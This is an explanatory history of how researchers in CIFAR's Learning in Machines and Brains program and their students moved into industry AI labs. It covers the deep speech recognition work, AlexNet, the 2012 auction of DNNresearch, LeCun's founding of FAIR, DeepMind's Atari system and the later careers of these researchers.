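# How members and students of CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains program moved into industry AI labs

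## The CIFAR program and its first links with companies, 2004 to 2012

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a research organization in Toronto that runs long-term networks of scientists, who keep their posts at universities and laboratories elsewhere. It opened in July 1982 as CIAR and took its present acronym in 2006, according to its timeline *40 years*. In 2004 it launched a program on neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. CIFAR first called the program Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception and now calls it Learning in Machines & Brains. From 2013 many of its members and their students took jobs at Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI. The best-known move came that year, when Google bought the company of three Toronto researchers after the success of their image-recognition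 network, AlexNet. By then several companies had been working with the program's members and students for years.

### A small program that paid for meetings

The program was the idea of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who already knew CIFAR well. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates his CIFAR fellowship from 1987, and he has told the institute that he came to Canada that year partly because of it. CIFAR's timeline places him in the first cohort of its original AI program in 1983, which looks like a mistake.

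According to the same CV, CIFAR paid $10,000 in 2003 for drafting a proposal, $2.5 million in 2004 for five years, and another $2.5 million in 2009 for five more. That is half a million dollars a year for a network spread across Canada and several other countries, or about four times the federal research grant of $122,000 a year that Hinton's own lab won in 2007.

Most of the program's visible activity was meetings. For the period from 2004 to April 2012, Hinton lists 17 CIFAR workshops that he organized or helped to organize, and seven five-day summer schools in Toronto. Many of the workshops took place in Vancouver in December, when the field's main conference, NIPS, often met nearby. Their subjects ranged from the perception of human motion to inhibitory neurons. A workshop in May 2011 covered machine learning on graphics processors, the hardware that deep networks soon came to depend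 on.

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were the other two members who mattered most for what came later. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, joined Hinton in proposing the program. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto before he went to AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, and he became a professor at New York University in 2003, according to Meta AI's profile *Yann LeCun*. Banks have used his handwriting recognition in cheque-reading machines since the mid-1990s, according to CIFAR's profile *Yann LeCun*, and by 2010 Google was using convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network he developed, to blur faces and licence plates in Street View.

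*Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), an article on CIFAR's website, lists the other early members. It names David Fleet, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas among the Canadian group, and Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among researchers from abroad. The list is retrospective and a little generous. Salakhutdinov, for example, was Hinton's doctoral student in Toronto until 2009, and the programme of the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006) puts him under "Talks by students".

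### Members, students and "alumni"

Members of CIFAR's programs are people it has invited to join as fellows, scholars or advisors. Students generally had no such appointment and came in through a supervisor who was a member, or through the summer schools, the first of which took 28 participants in 2005. At the 2006 school, Hinton and LeCun lectured, and the student speakers included Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Hugo Larochelle and Nicolas Le Roux. In 2007, at the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, Bengio lectured and Ilya Sutskever, who later wrote the AlexNet paper with two others, gave a talk on modelling sequences.

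Junior fellows were an exception, because they did hold CIFAR appointments. CIFAR ran a Junior Fellow Academy for early-career researchers from 2008 to 2015, and Bengio circulated a notice for one junior fellowship in the program, starting in July 2013 alongside a postdoctoral post in Montreal.

People use "alumni" loosely for both members and students, and Sandusky applies it to everyone who has attended the summer school, more than 2,700 people over 20 years. This loose usage affects how much credit CIFAR can take. A student who went from Hinton's lab to a company had spent years in that lab, and CIFAR's direct part in their training may have been a few weeks of meetings. CIFAR also contributed indirectly by keeping the supervisors in touch with one another, which is harder to measure.

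### Deep learning

Deep learning means training a neural network with many layers, so that the network learns its own features from data. Raw information, such as the value of each pixel in a photograph, enters at the input layer, and each hidden layer after it adds a further level of abstraction, as CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* explains. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies each output y_i from the layer below by a weight w_ij, adds the results to a constant b_j to get a total x_j, and typically converts that total into a number between 0 and 1 with the function y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)). To train the network, the programmer feeds in examples with known answers. An algorithm then measures the error at the output, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. This method is called backpropagation,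 and Hinton had published on it with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986.

Backpropagation used to go wrong in networks with many layers. The error signals could differ greatly in size between layers, and a large network could fit chance patterns in its training examples that did not hold for other data. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around these problems, called pre-training. Each layer first learns, without labels, to model the patterns of activity in the layer below it. Backpropagation begins after all the layers have been trained this way, so it starts from weights that are already reasonable.

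### Speech recognition

Companies began using deep neural networks on a large scale for speech recognition. The main account of this is *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google.

A speech recognizer of the 2000s cut a recording into short frames and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing its sound. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented the order of sounds by treating each speech sound, or phone, as a short chain of states, with a probability for every step from one state to the next. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) scored how well a frame matched a state by describing the state's typical sounds as a blend of many bell curves.

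GMMs were easy to fit, and engineers had spent decades refining them. But Hinton and colleagues argued in their review that GMMs used parameters inefficiently. They gave the example of points that lie close to the surface of a sphere, which a suitable model can describe with a few parameters but a GMM needs a very large number of bell curves to describe. Speech is similar, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things, even if the recording contains many coefficients. The usual kind of GMM also gained little from using several neighbouring frames at once.

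Two of Hinton's doctoral students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, worked with him on a network that replaced the GMM and left the HMM in place. The network took in a window of consecutive frames and produced a probability for each HMM state. Dividing that probability by how often the state occurs gives the kind of score an HMM needs, since p(sound | state) is proportional to p(state | sound) / p(state). This was convenient for companies, because they could replace one part of a recognizer and leave the search for the most likely sentence largely unchanged.

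The three presented the work in December 2009 at a NIPS workshop that Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft Research held with Hinton. They tested it on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences. The 2012 review gives a phone error rate of 22.4% for a pre-trained six-layer network, 23.4% for the same network without pre-training, and 24.8% for the hidden trajectory model, a rival method from Deng and Yu. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013), Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury called the first results only slightly better than the best existing single system. Microsoft became interested because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network was picking up something the older approach missed.

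The students then began to publish with company researchers. Mohamed wrote a 2010 paper with Yu and Deng, and Dahl worked with the same group on papers from 2010 to 2012. Both also co-wrote a 2011 paper with IBM researchers. A third student, Navdeep Jaitly, published with Patrick Nguyen, Andrew Senior and Vincent Vanhoucke of Google in 2012. The papers show when the students worked with each company, but not whether they were interns there or collaborated from outside. The 2012 review describes all three as doctoral students at Toronto. Hinton also gave three talks at Microsoft's Redmond laboratory in 2009, spoke to Google's machine learning group in 2010, and visited IBM's speech group in 2010 and 2011.

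The companies had far more recorded speech than TIMIT contained. Dahl and the Microsoft group started with 24 hours of spoken searches from the Bing mobile application, which included background music and sloppy pronunciation. Because a phone (a single speech sound) sounds different depending on its neighbours, they also had the network predict 761 context-dependent states instead of the simpler ones used on TIMIT, and this change proved crucial. The results that Hinton and colleagues collected for five tasks are below. The Bing figures give the share of sentences with an error, and the others give the share of words.

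| Task | Training data for the network | Older system (GMM) | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (Microsoft) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard conversations (Microsoft) | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news (IBM) | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0%, with much more data | 12.3% |
| YouTube (Google) | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |

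The gains are uneven. IBM's is small, and the YouTube system still got almost half the words wrong. The Switchboard result is striking because the error rate fell by a third on a public benchmark, where other laboratories could check the comparison. An older system needed 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to reach an error rate of 18.6%.

The Switchboard result makes it harder to argue that only a few Toronto students knew how to use the method. Seide, Li and Yu got the largest gain of all in 2011 by applying the Bing recipe unaltered, and their paper had no Toronto author, so Microsoft's own staff could by then do the work themselves. Pre-training, the original trick, also turned out not to be essential. It lowered the Switchboard error rate by less than one percentage point, and the review attributes most of the improvement to the use of neighbouring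 frames and context-dependent states. Dahl, who later joined Google, writes that he and his collaborators trained the first successful deep acoustic models. That claim seems fair only with the word "successful", because researchers had tried shallower networks on speech two decades earlier and found the benefit too small to displace GMMs.

### Gifts and an advisory seat

Companies gave Hinton's group little money in these years. Hinton records gifts from Microsoft of $10,000 in 2007, $20,000 in 2010 and $20,000 in 2011, and describes the last as "yet another unsolicited gift". Google gave $40,000 in 2008 for semantic hashing, which gives similar documents similar short codes so that a computer can find them quickly. Salakhutdinov had presented the method at the program's summer school the year before. Google gave another $22,250 for speech recognition in 2011 and the same amount in 2012.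 The six gifts total $134,500, slightly more than one year of the lab's federal grant. The lab did not depend on this money, but the gifts suggest that the companies were paying attention to its work, and Google's later gifts were for the same subject that Jaitly was working on with Google's staff.

He too already had ties to companies. Apple had paid for his research on neural networks in speech recognition as early as 1988, and he sat on the technical advisory board of Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, from 2000 to 2006. From 2012 to 2014 he was on the advisory board of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. For part of that time he also worked half-time for Google.

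### Why companies wanted the people

Companies had reason to pay heavily for Toronto's students even though Microsoft could repeat the method without them, partly because no one understood well why it worked. Deng and colleagues admitted that the first recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses", and that training was too slow for the experiments that would have shown which guesses mattered. They also said that choosing settings, such as the number of layers and the speed of learning, took skill and experience, and that this was a major barrier to using deep networks. The settings interact, and in 2013 testing even one combination took a lot of computation. Someone who had trained hundreds of these networks could save a company months, and could apply that experience to images or text, where no recipe existed yet.

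Such people were scarce. Hinton's CV lists ten doctorates completed under him from 2009 to 2014, including those of Mohamed, Jaitly and Sutskever. Bengio and LeCun were training others, but the total was still tiny compared with the number of products at Google or Microsoft that handled speech, pictures or text.

Google made a research grant of $1 million for 2013 and 2014, with Hinton in charge and Zemel, Salakhutdinov, LeCun and Bengio as his partners. The five researchers' grant came to half a million dollars a year, as much as CIFAR had been spending on the entire program.

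## The hires of 2013: Hinton's company at Google and LeCun at Facebook

Google was also buying Hinton's company around the time that grant began. The company was worth buying because of AlexNet, a network that Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built in 2012 for the ImageNet contest. Each entrant wrote a program to name the object in a photograph, and the program failed on that photograph if its five best guesses did not include the right name. Hinton told Tom Mitchell in *Machine Learning* (2026), a podcast on the history of the field, that the best older systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%, while AlexNet's was 15% or 16%, "depending on how you count it".

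### Why AlexNet made three people expensive

According to Hinton, LeCun also realized that a neural network could win, but no student or postdoc in his New York lab would take on the project. In Toronto, Sutskever pushed for it and prepared the images, and Krizhevsky wrote the code, which ran on two Nvidia graphics processors in his bedroom. Hinton joked in 2025 that the lab had paid for the processors and Krizhevsky's parents for the electricity, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a conversation at the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS).

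Hinton says he added a few ideas himself. One was to replace the function that squeezed each unit's total x into a number between 0 and 1 with the simpler y = max(0, x). The older function's slope is at most 1/4 and is close to zero when x is large, so error signals fade as backpropagation carries them down through the layers, whereas the slope of max(0, x) is 1 for every positive x. Another idea was to train on large patches cut from each photograph, so that the same object appeared in slightly different positions. The third was dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Hinton estimates that dropout gained about one percentage point.

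The big companies already knew that deep networks worked for speech. Hinton argues that when the same approach also won at image recognition, they saw that it would work for perception in general. He also thinks that he, LeCun, Bengio and a few others had got the best students who believed in neural networks, because MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had nobody in the field. But Stanford had Andrew Ng, a program member who was working on deep learning.

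Whoever bought Hinton's company would get only a head start, because the Toronto group had already described its method in a nine-page paper. Andrew Zisserman, until then one of Hinton's most vigorous opponents, accepted the result and switched to neural networks. Hinton recalls that after about a year Zisserman's group was making better networks than Toronto's.

### Baidu's offer and a company with no products

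The first offer came from Baidu, the Chinese technology company. Kai Yu, a Baidu researcher who had met Hinton at a workshop in Canada, emailed him days after the paper came out. A Baidu vice president then offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his students for a few years, according to Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. Hinton, who was already in touch with several other companies, asked Baidu whether he could invite other offers before accepting. Baidu agreed, and probably lost its best chance to hire them by doing so.

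Two of Hinton's students talked him into founding a company. They had realized that Baidu and its rivals would pay far more to buy a company than to hire a few academics, even though the result would be similar. At NeurIPS in 2025, Hinton compared acquisition money with salary money and said "one's 10 times bigger than the other". Presumably an employer has to keep new salaries in some proportion to those of its existing staff, but has no such limit on what it pays for a company. The three founded DNNresearch in November 2012. It had no products and no plans to make any, and its website showed only its name.

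Nobody knew what Hinton's company was worth, so an auction suited the sellers. In Metz's account, a Toronto lawyer told Hinton he could either hire a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or hold an auction. Hinton himself credits the idea to Craig Boutilier, an auction expert whom he remembers as the chair of his department. Both may well have advised him.

### The auction at Lake Tahoe

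The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old startup in London. Hinton knew most of them well. He had joined DeepMind's advisory board that year, and Microsoft had been sending his lab gifts. He had also spent the summer at Google under Jeff Dean, one of its leading engineers. Jacobs, in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, calls him a "64-year-old intern". No Canadian company bid. Hinton said at NeurIPS that he had once offered Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, better speech recognition for free, with an intern to deliver it, and that the company was not interested.

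The auction took place in December 2012, during the NIPS conference at Lake Tahoe. Hinton ran it by email from room 731 of a casino hotel, typing on a laptop that stood on an upturned waste bin because a bad back kept him from sitting. Each day he set a time for bidding to start. After every bid, the companies had an hour from the time stamped on the email to raise the price by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the auction ended. Hinton did not tell the bidders who they were bidding against. Microsoft objected to his using Gmail because Google could in principle read its rivals' bids, but it eventually agreed.

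DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price climbed towards $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million, after Hinton had paused the auction to talk to one of the bidders. At $24 million, an executive in Beijing took over Baidu's bidding from Yu. Only Baidu and Google were then left. They usually waited until the last minute or two of the hour to bid, and Hinton eventually cut the bidding window to 30 minutes. Near midnight, with the price at $44 million, he suspended the bidding so that he could sleep. He decided overnight to sell to Google, and the next day he wrote to say that the auction was over.

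Google's people thought Hinton was joking, since the price was still going up. He told Mitchell that $44 million seemed like as much money as anybody could possibly want, and that the three of them had become much more concerned about who they would work for. He had got on very well with Dean's group over the summer. He also could not fly because of his back, which made a job with a company in Beijing hard to imagine.

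The auction may not have been fully open. Metz writes that Hinton had wanted Google to win all along, and even Yu guessed that Hinton would end up at an American company. Baidu's bids still raised the price Google paid to nearly four times Baidu's own first offer. By Metz's account, Yu did not feel cheated, because the contest had persuaded his superiors that deep learning was important.

Google never disclosed what it paid. The $44 million figure comes from Metz's reporting and Hinton's later interviews. Hinton had signed contracts with Google, Microsoft and Baidu promising not to reveal who he had talked to, and in 2017 he still declined to mention DeepMind. Metz named all four companies in 2021.

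### What Google got, and on what terms

According to Hinton's CV, the company sold its intellectual property to Google in March 2013. But he told Mitchell that DNNresearch existed only for an acqui-hire, in which one company buys another to get its staff. That seems the better description of the sale, since the company had three people and its method was published.

Krizhevsky and Sutskever were to move to Google, while Hinton was to divide his time between Google and the university, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). He would work at Google's Toronto office and spend several months a year at its headquarters in California. The deal would also support his graduate students, who stayed in the department with their academic freedom protected. His CV lists the Google job as half-time throughout, first as Distinguished Researcher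 and, from October 2016, as a vice president and Engineering Fellow.

The university presented all this as good news. Sven Dickinson, then chair of the computer science department, called it "a great opportunity for the department" and a way to strengthen its ties with Google. But Hinton told Mitchell that in about 2012 or 2013 the department refused to hire Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students, because it had already filled its quota of neural network researchers. Salakhutdinov got a job in statistics instead, and Carnegie Mellon University later hired him away. The university might tell this story differently, but if the department did think it had enough neural network researchers, it was poorly placed to compete with Google for them.

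Hinton became an emeritus professor in January 2014, ten months after the sale. He continued to supervise his students, and at least two of them, George Dahl and Yichuan Tang, finished their doctorates in 2015.

Google also gave money for research, separately from the purchase. The university mentioned a recent $600,000 gift to Hinton's group for further work on neural networks. Hinton's CV lists no gift of that size, only the $1 million grant for 2013 and 2014 that he shared with LeCun, Bengio and two Toronto colleagues. If the five had divided the grant equally, the three at Toronto would have received $600,000, so the gift may have been their share. This is only a guess based on the amounts, and the university called the money a gift, not a grant.

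Google put the group's work into a product before it bought the company. Hinton says the Toronto approach to speech recognition reached Android phones in 2012, and that Android then caught up with Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

### Facebook and LeCun

In an interview with M. L. Ball for New York University's Center for Data Science, LeCun said that Facebook wanted to get into deep learning and called both him and Bengio for advice. The company then put LeCun in touch with its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and asked whether he would join.

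LeCun turned Facebook down because he was happy at the university, did not want to leave New York, and was working on things he could not do in industry, such as computational neuroscience and robotics. Facebook asked him who else was good, and he gave several names. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then told him by phone that he wanted to create a research lab, but LeCun repeated that he was staying where he was. They talked again in person when LeCun visited California. By then Facebook had accepted his two conditions, that he could stay part-time at the university and did not have to move.

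On 9 December 2013, LeCun announced that he would direct Facebook's new artificial intelligence laboratory, which became known as FAIR. In his post, reprinted in Drobnis's *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), he wrote that he would "remain a professor at New York University on a part-time basis" and ended with "And we are hiring!" The laboratory would have teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and LeCun was to start in January, according to AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013).

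AFP described the plan as a partnership between Facebook and the university. In practice the partnership seems to have consisted mostly of LeCun working at both places. Facebook's office at 770 Broadway was just up the street from his university lab. He kept that lab, with its students and postdocs, and went on teaching, but gave up his post as director of the Center for Data Science, which he had founded. He also expected the lab to work more on principles and less on applications. That would affect the university even though he stayed, because applied problems, and the students who liked them, now had a better-funded place to go nearby.

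LeCun thought the university would gain from the arrangement. He told Ball that it was creating a lot of interest in the center, and that students, postdocs and faculty who had once hesitated about the university were now considering it. He was not a neutral judge, and he gave no numbers to support the claim.

Facebook's motives were more practical. Zuckerberg had told investors in October that the company had formed a working group in September to do AI research using "all of the knowledge that people have shared on Facebook". New York had people with industrial research experience, and LeCun said many Europeans would move there but not to California.

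### Two different bargains

Hinton auctioned his company among four bidders and sold it to Google. LeCun negotiated only with Facebook, turned it down more than once, and joined after it agreed to his conditions. Neither side published his salary. Both men had what is now called a dual affiliation, working part of the week for a company while keeping a university post.

The bigger difference was in their jobs. Hinton and his students joined a deep learning group that Google already had under Dean. Facebook asked LeCun, who had run a research department at AT&T, to build a laboratory "from scratch", as he put it. Google initially took more from academia, hiring two young researchers full-time and Hinton half-time, while Facebook got only part of LeCun's time. But LeCun's job was to recruit, and many of the qualified people were his own students or his friends' students. Over time, a new laboratory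 could draw far more people out of universities than the purchase of a company with three employees.

### Hinton and Krizhevsky after Google

The two students left Google first. Sutskever went to OpenAI around 2015, and Krizhevsky left in 2017.

Hinton stayed at Google for ten years, until 2023. He told Mitchell that he had talked little about the risks of AI until he left, and that early in 2023 he had realized there was "a huge existential threat" that he had not fully appreciated. He argues that digital minds can share what they learn much faster than people can. Many copies of one network can each train on different data, work out how their weights should change, and pool the changes so that all the copies stay identical. He estimates that with a trillion weights, each exchange moves something like a trillion bits, compared with perhaps 100 in a human sentence. By that count, the machines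 share about ten billion times as much in each exchange, though this overstates the difference because many of the pooled changes must be redundant.

Hinton thinks AI will probably become much more intelligent than people within about 20 years, but very likely not within five. He wants countries to set up research institutes to work on making such systems care more about people than about themselves, and to share the results even if they share nothing else. After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He remains an emeritus professor at Toronto. His CV lists him as unpaid chief scientific adviser since 2017 to the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city.

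### LeCun's exit from Meta

LeCun stayed for about 12 years at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. His position weakened in 2025. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*).

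The disagreement was also about research. Llama 4, Meta's latest large language model, had done worse than the company hoped, and Zuckerberg wanted to release language models and products quickly. LeCun had long argued in public that such models would never reason or plan as well as people do. Former employees told *Fortune* that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured its commercial teams, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The reporting line and the strategy are hard to separate as LeCun's reasons for leaving, because both came from Meta's decision to put products first.

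LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to *杨立昆*, a page about him on the Chinese news site DoNews. He is executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and Alex LeBrun is chief executive. In December the company sought €500 million at a €3 billion valuation. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. That first round was more than 20 times what Google had reportedly paid for DNNresearch, which also had no product.

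AMI Labs is building what LeCun calls world models. These learn from video and spatial data as well as text, and are meant to predict what will happen next and what an action would cause. His preferred design, JEPA, converts a scene into a more abstract description and predicts the missing parts of that description rather than every pixel. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. LeCun has said that world models may take about a decade to mature.

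Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) calls the company one of the best-funded contrarian bets in AI, and notes that papers from LeCun's own circle in May found current world models still brittle. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July. He also disagrees with Hinton about the danger of AI, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about it causing human extinction.

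He kept his chair at New York University through all of this, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* (2026) introduced him as both a professor there and AMI's executive chairman. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on 29 October reporting that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The result fits his case against relying on size, but AMI's investors will also want to know whether such a model can do the work that customers now buy from language-model companies.

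## Students and associates at Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI

Google employed people from the program before it bought DNNresearch. Andrew Ng, a program member at Stanford, helped Jeff Dean start the deep learning group that became Google Brain in 2011. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, one of LeCun's doctoral students, had also worked with Hinton in Toronto and was at Google by 2012. That year the group trained a very large network on unlabeled stills from YouTube videos and found that one of its units responded to cats' faces. CIFAR still displays the cat image on the program's web page. The network achieved 16% accuracy on a much harder test, sorting photographs into about 20,000 categories, though Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that figure in *Ego, fear and money* as its accuracy at identifying cats.

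### Google Brain

Ilya Sutskever came to Google with DNNresearch in March 2013. He had finished his doctorate under Hinton the year before, with a thesis on training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier items.

In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used such networks to translate English into French. One network turned the English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network started from that list and wrote the French one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability that depended on the list and on the words already written. Five of these systems working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one by a person, against 33.3 for an older system built from tables of phrases. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised a single system's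 score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because the first English words then came right before the first French ones.

The same year, Bengio's lab in Montreal published a design very similar to Google's. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio then improved it by adding attention, which lets the second network use individual words of the original instead of relying on one summary. Cho was a postdoc in the lab and is now an associate fellow of the program. Sutskever's training run took about ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, so a university group could still compete in 2014.

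Navdeep Jaitly completed his doctorate under Hinton in 2014 and was at Google Brain by 2015. The speech recognizers he had worked on as a student relied on a hidden Markov model for the order of sounds. At Google, he worked with William Chan, Le and Vinyals to build a simpler recognizer without one. One network processed the recording and another produced the words letter by letter, using attention to find the relevant stretch of sound. With a separate language model helping to choose between candidate sentences, it got 10.3% of words wrong on Google's voice searches, compared with 8.0% for Google's best conventional system.

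George Dahl continued his student work on chemistry at Google. As a student, he led the team that won a contest, set by the drug company Merck, to predict the activity of molecules, and his 2015 thesis covered computational chemistry as well as speech. Dahl describes himself as a research scientist on the Brain team in Mountain View. He gives no date for the move, but by 2017 he was publishing on molecules with Google colleagues. Their network treated a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each atom had a list of numbers, which was updated at every step using messages from the other atoms. After the last step, the network combined all the lists to predict a property of the whole molecule. On a standard collection of small molecules, its predictions were close enough to the results of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation to count as chemically accurate for 11 of 13 properties.

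In November 2016, Google opened a Brain group in Montreal and hired Hugo Larochelle from Twitter to lead it, according to *Google Adds More Brainpower to Artificial Intelligence Research Unit in Canada* (Vanian, 2016). Larochelle had been Bengio's doctoral student and then a postdoc with Hinton. Google also promised $4.5 million over three years to Bengio's institute, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), partly for Bengio's own projects. Shibl Mourad, Google's head of engineering in Montreal, said the city's two main universities had more than 150 deep learning researchers, including students, and called this the largest academic concentration in the world.

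So Google was opening an office where the researchers already were. The money was small compared with the $213 million that the federal government had granted to Montreal universities and labs two months earlier. Larochelle came from Twitter rather than directly from a university, though he had once been a professor at Sherbrooke. At Google he continued the work he had been doing at Twitter on learning from very few examples. In 2019 his group and its partners released Meta-Dataset, which combined ten image collections to test whether a network could learn new categories from a few pictures of each.

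### DeepMind and the Atari system

DeepMind began hiring people connected to the program while it was still a small independent company. Volodymyr Mnih joined in 2013, the year he finished his doctorate with Hinton on labelling aerial images. He already knew how to make networks run fast. In Toronto he had written cudamat, a library for matrix arithmetic on graphics processors, which Dahl still recommends to anyone using Dahl's old code.

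At DeepMind, Mnih was the lead author of a paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari video games. Its inputs were the last four frames of the screen, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and changes in the score. Its developers did not give it the rules or identify which shapes were enemies.

For each situation s and joystick action a, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward it could expect if it took that action and played well afterwards. Later points counted for slightly less than immediate ones. The system usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acted at random to keep exploring. At first all its moves were random, and this gradually fell to one in ten.

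After each action the system received a reward r, which could be zero, and saw a new situation s′. This gave it a better estimate of what the action had been worth:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next. Backpropagation then adjusted the weights to shrink the squared difference between this target and the original Q(s, a). When a ball hits a brick in Breakout, for example, the network first learns to assign a high value to the moment just before the hit, then to the moment before that, and eventually to moving the paddle under the ball.

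Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive frames look almost the same, so a network that trains on them in order learns from a lopsided sample of the game, and the targets shift whenever the weights do. Mnih and his colleagues dealt with the first problem by storing the last million steps of play and training on small random batches of them. In 2015 they reduced the second by computing the targets with an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally.

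The first version, in December 2013, played seven games and beat a human expert at three. It averaged 168 points at Breakout against the expert's 31, but only 1,705 at Seaquest against 28,010. The games it did badly at tended to need a long-term strategy. By 2015 the improved system had reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

Much of the network came from the program's labs. It was a convolutional network of the kind LeCun developed, and its units used the function max(0, x), which both LeCun's and Hinton's students had studied. It was trained with RMSProp, a rule Hinton had presented in his 2012 online course, which scales each weight's changes according to the recent size of its error signal. But the learning method, Q-learning, dates from Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis at Cambridge, and Mnih's co-authors David Silver and Martin Riedmiller were specialists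 in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards.

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration of the Atari player and wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had already concluded from the auction of DNNresearch that he could not stay independent while big companies were bidding for researchers. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept their two conditions, a ban on military use and independent oversight of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the lab built. Google accepted both conditions and offered $650 million, and the sale was completed in January 2014. The price was nearly 15 times what Google had reportedly paid for DNNresearch, Hinton's company. Mnih and his colleagues now worked for the same company as Hinton, their former supervisor.

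### Others at DeepMind

Andriy Mnih finished his doctorate under Hinton in 2009, working on language models and on predicting people's preferences. He then went to the Gatsby Unit in London, a neuroscience institute whose founding director was Hinton. By 2013 he was at DeepMind, where he continued to work on language. A language model normally has to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, which is slow, so Mnih trained his to tell the real next word from a few random ones. He and Koray Kavukcuoglu used this method to learn numerical representations of words, matching the best published results with a quarter of the data and less than a tenth of the computing time.

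Alex Graves held a CIFAR junior fellowship in Hinton's group, a more direct tie to the program than most students had. In 2013 he, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton used a deep recurrent network to bring the phone error rate on TIMIT, the small speech collection, down to 17.7%. Graves was at DeepMind by the end of that year and co-wrote the Atari paper. In 2014 he and two colleagues gave a recurrent network a separate memory it could read and write. The network learned simple procedures, such as copying a list, from examples, and could then copy lists much longer than those it had trained on.

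Nando de Freitas, a member of the program rather than a student, was a professor at Oxford when Google bought his start-up, Dark Blue Labs, for DeepMind in October 2014. He kept part of his Oxford job at first. He specialized in Bayesian optimization, which chooses a program's settings automatically. It fits a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, then uses it to pick the most promising combination to try next. DeepMind applied it to AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, before the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The tuned version won 66.5% of its games against the version it replaced. Companies had hired Hinton's students partly because choosing settings took so much experience, and de Freitas's method automated some of that work.

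Kavukcuoglu, who completed his doctorate with LeCun at New York University in 2011, rose highest. He also helped write Torch7, the software DeepMind used for most of its research until 2016. In August 2026 Google made him senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. News reports often call him the lab's chief, which describes his role accurately, but he does not have the title of chief executive.

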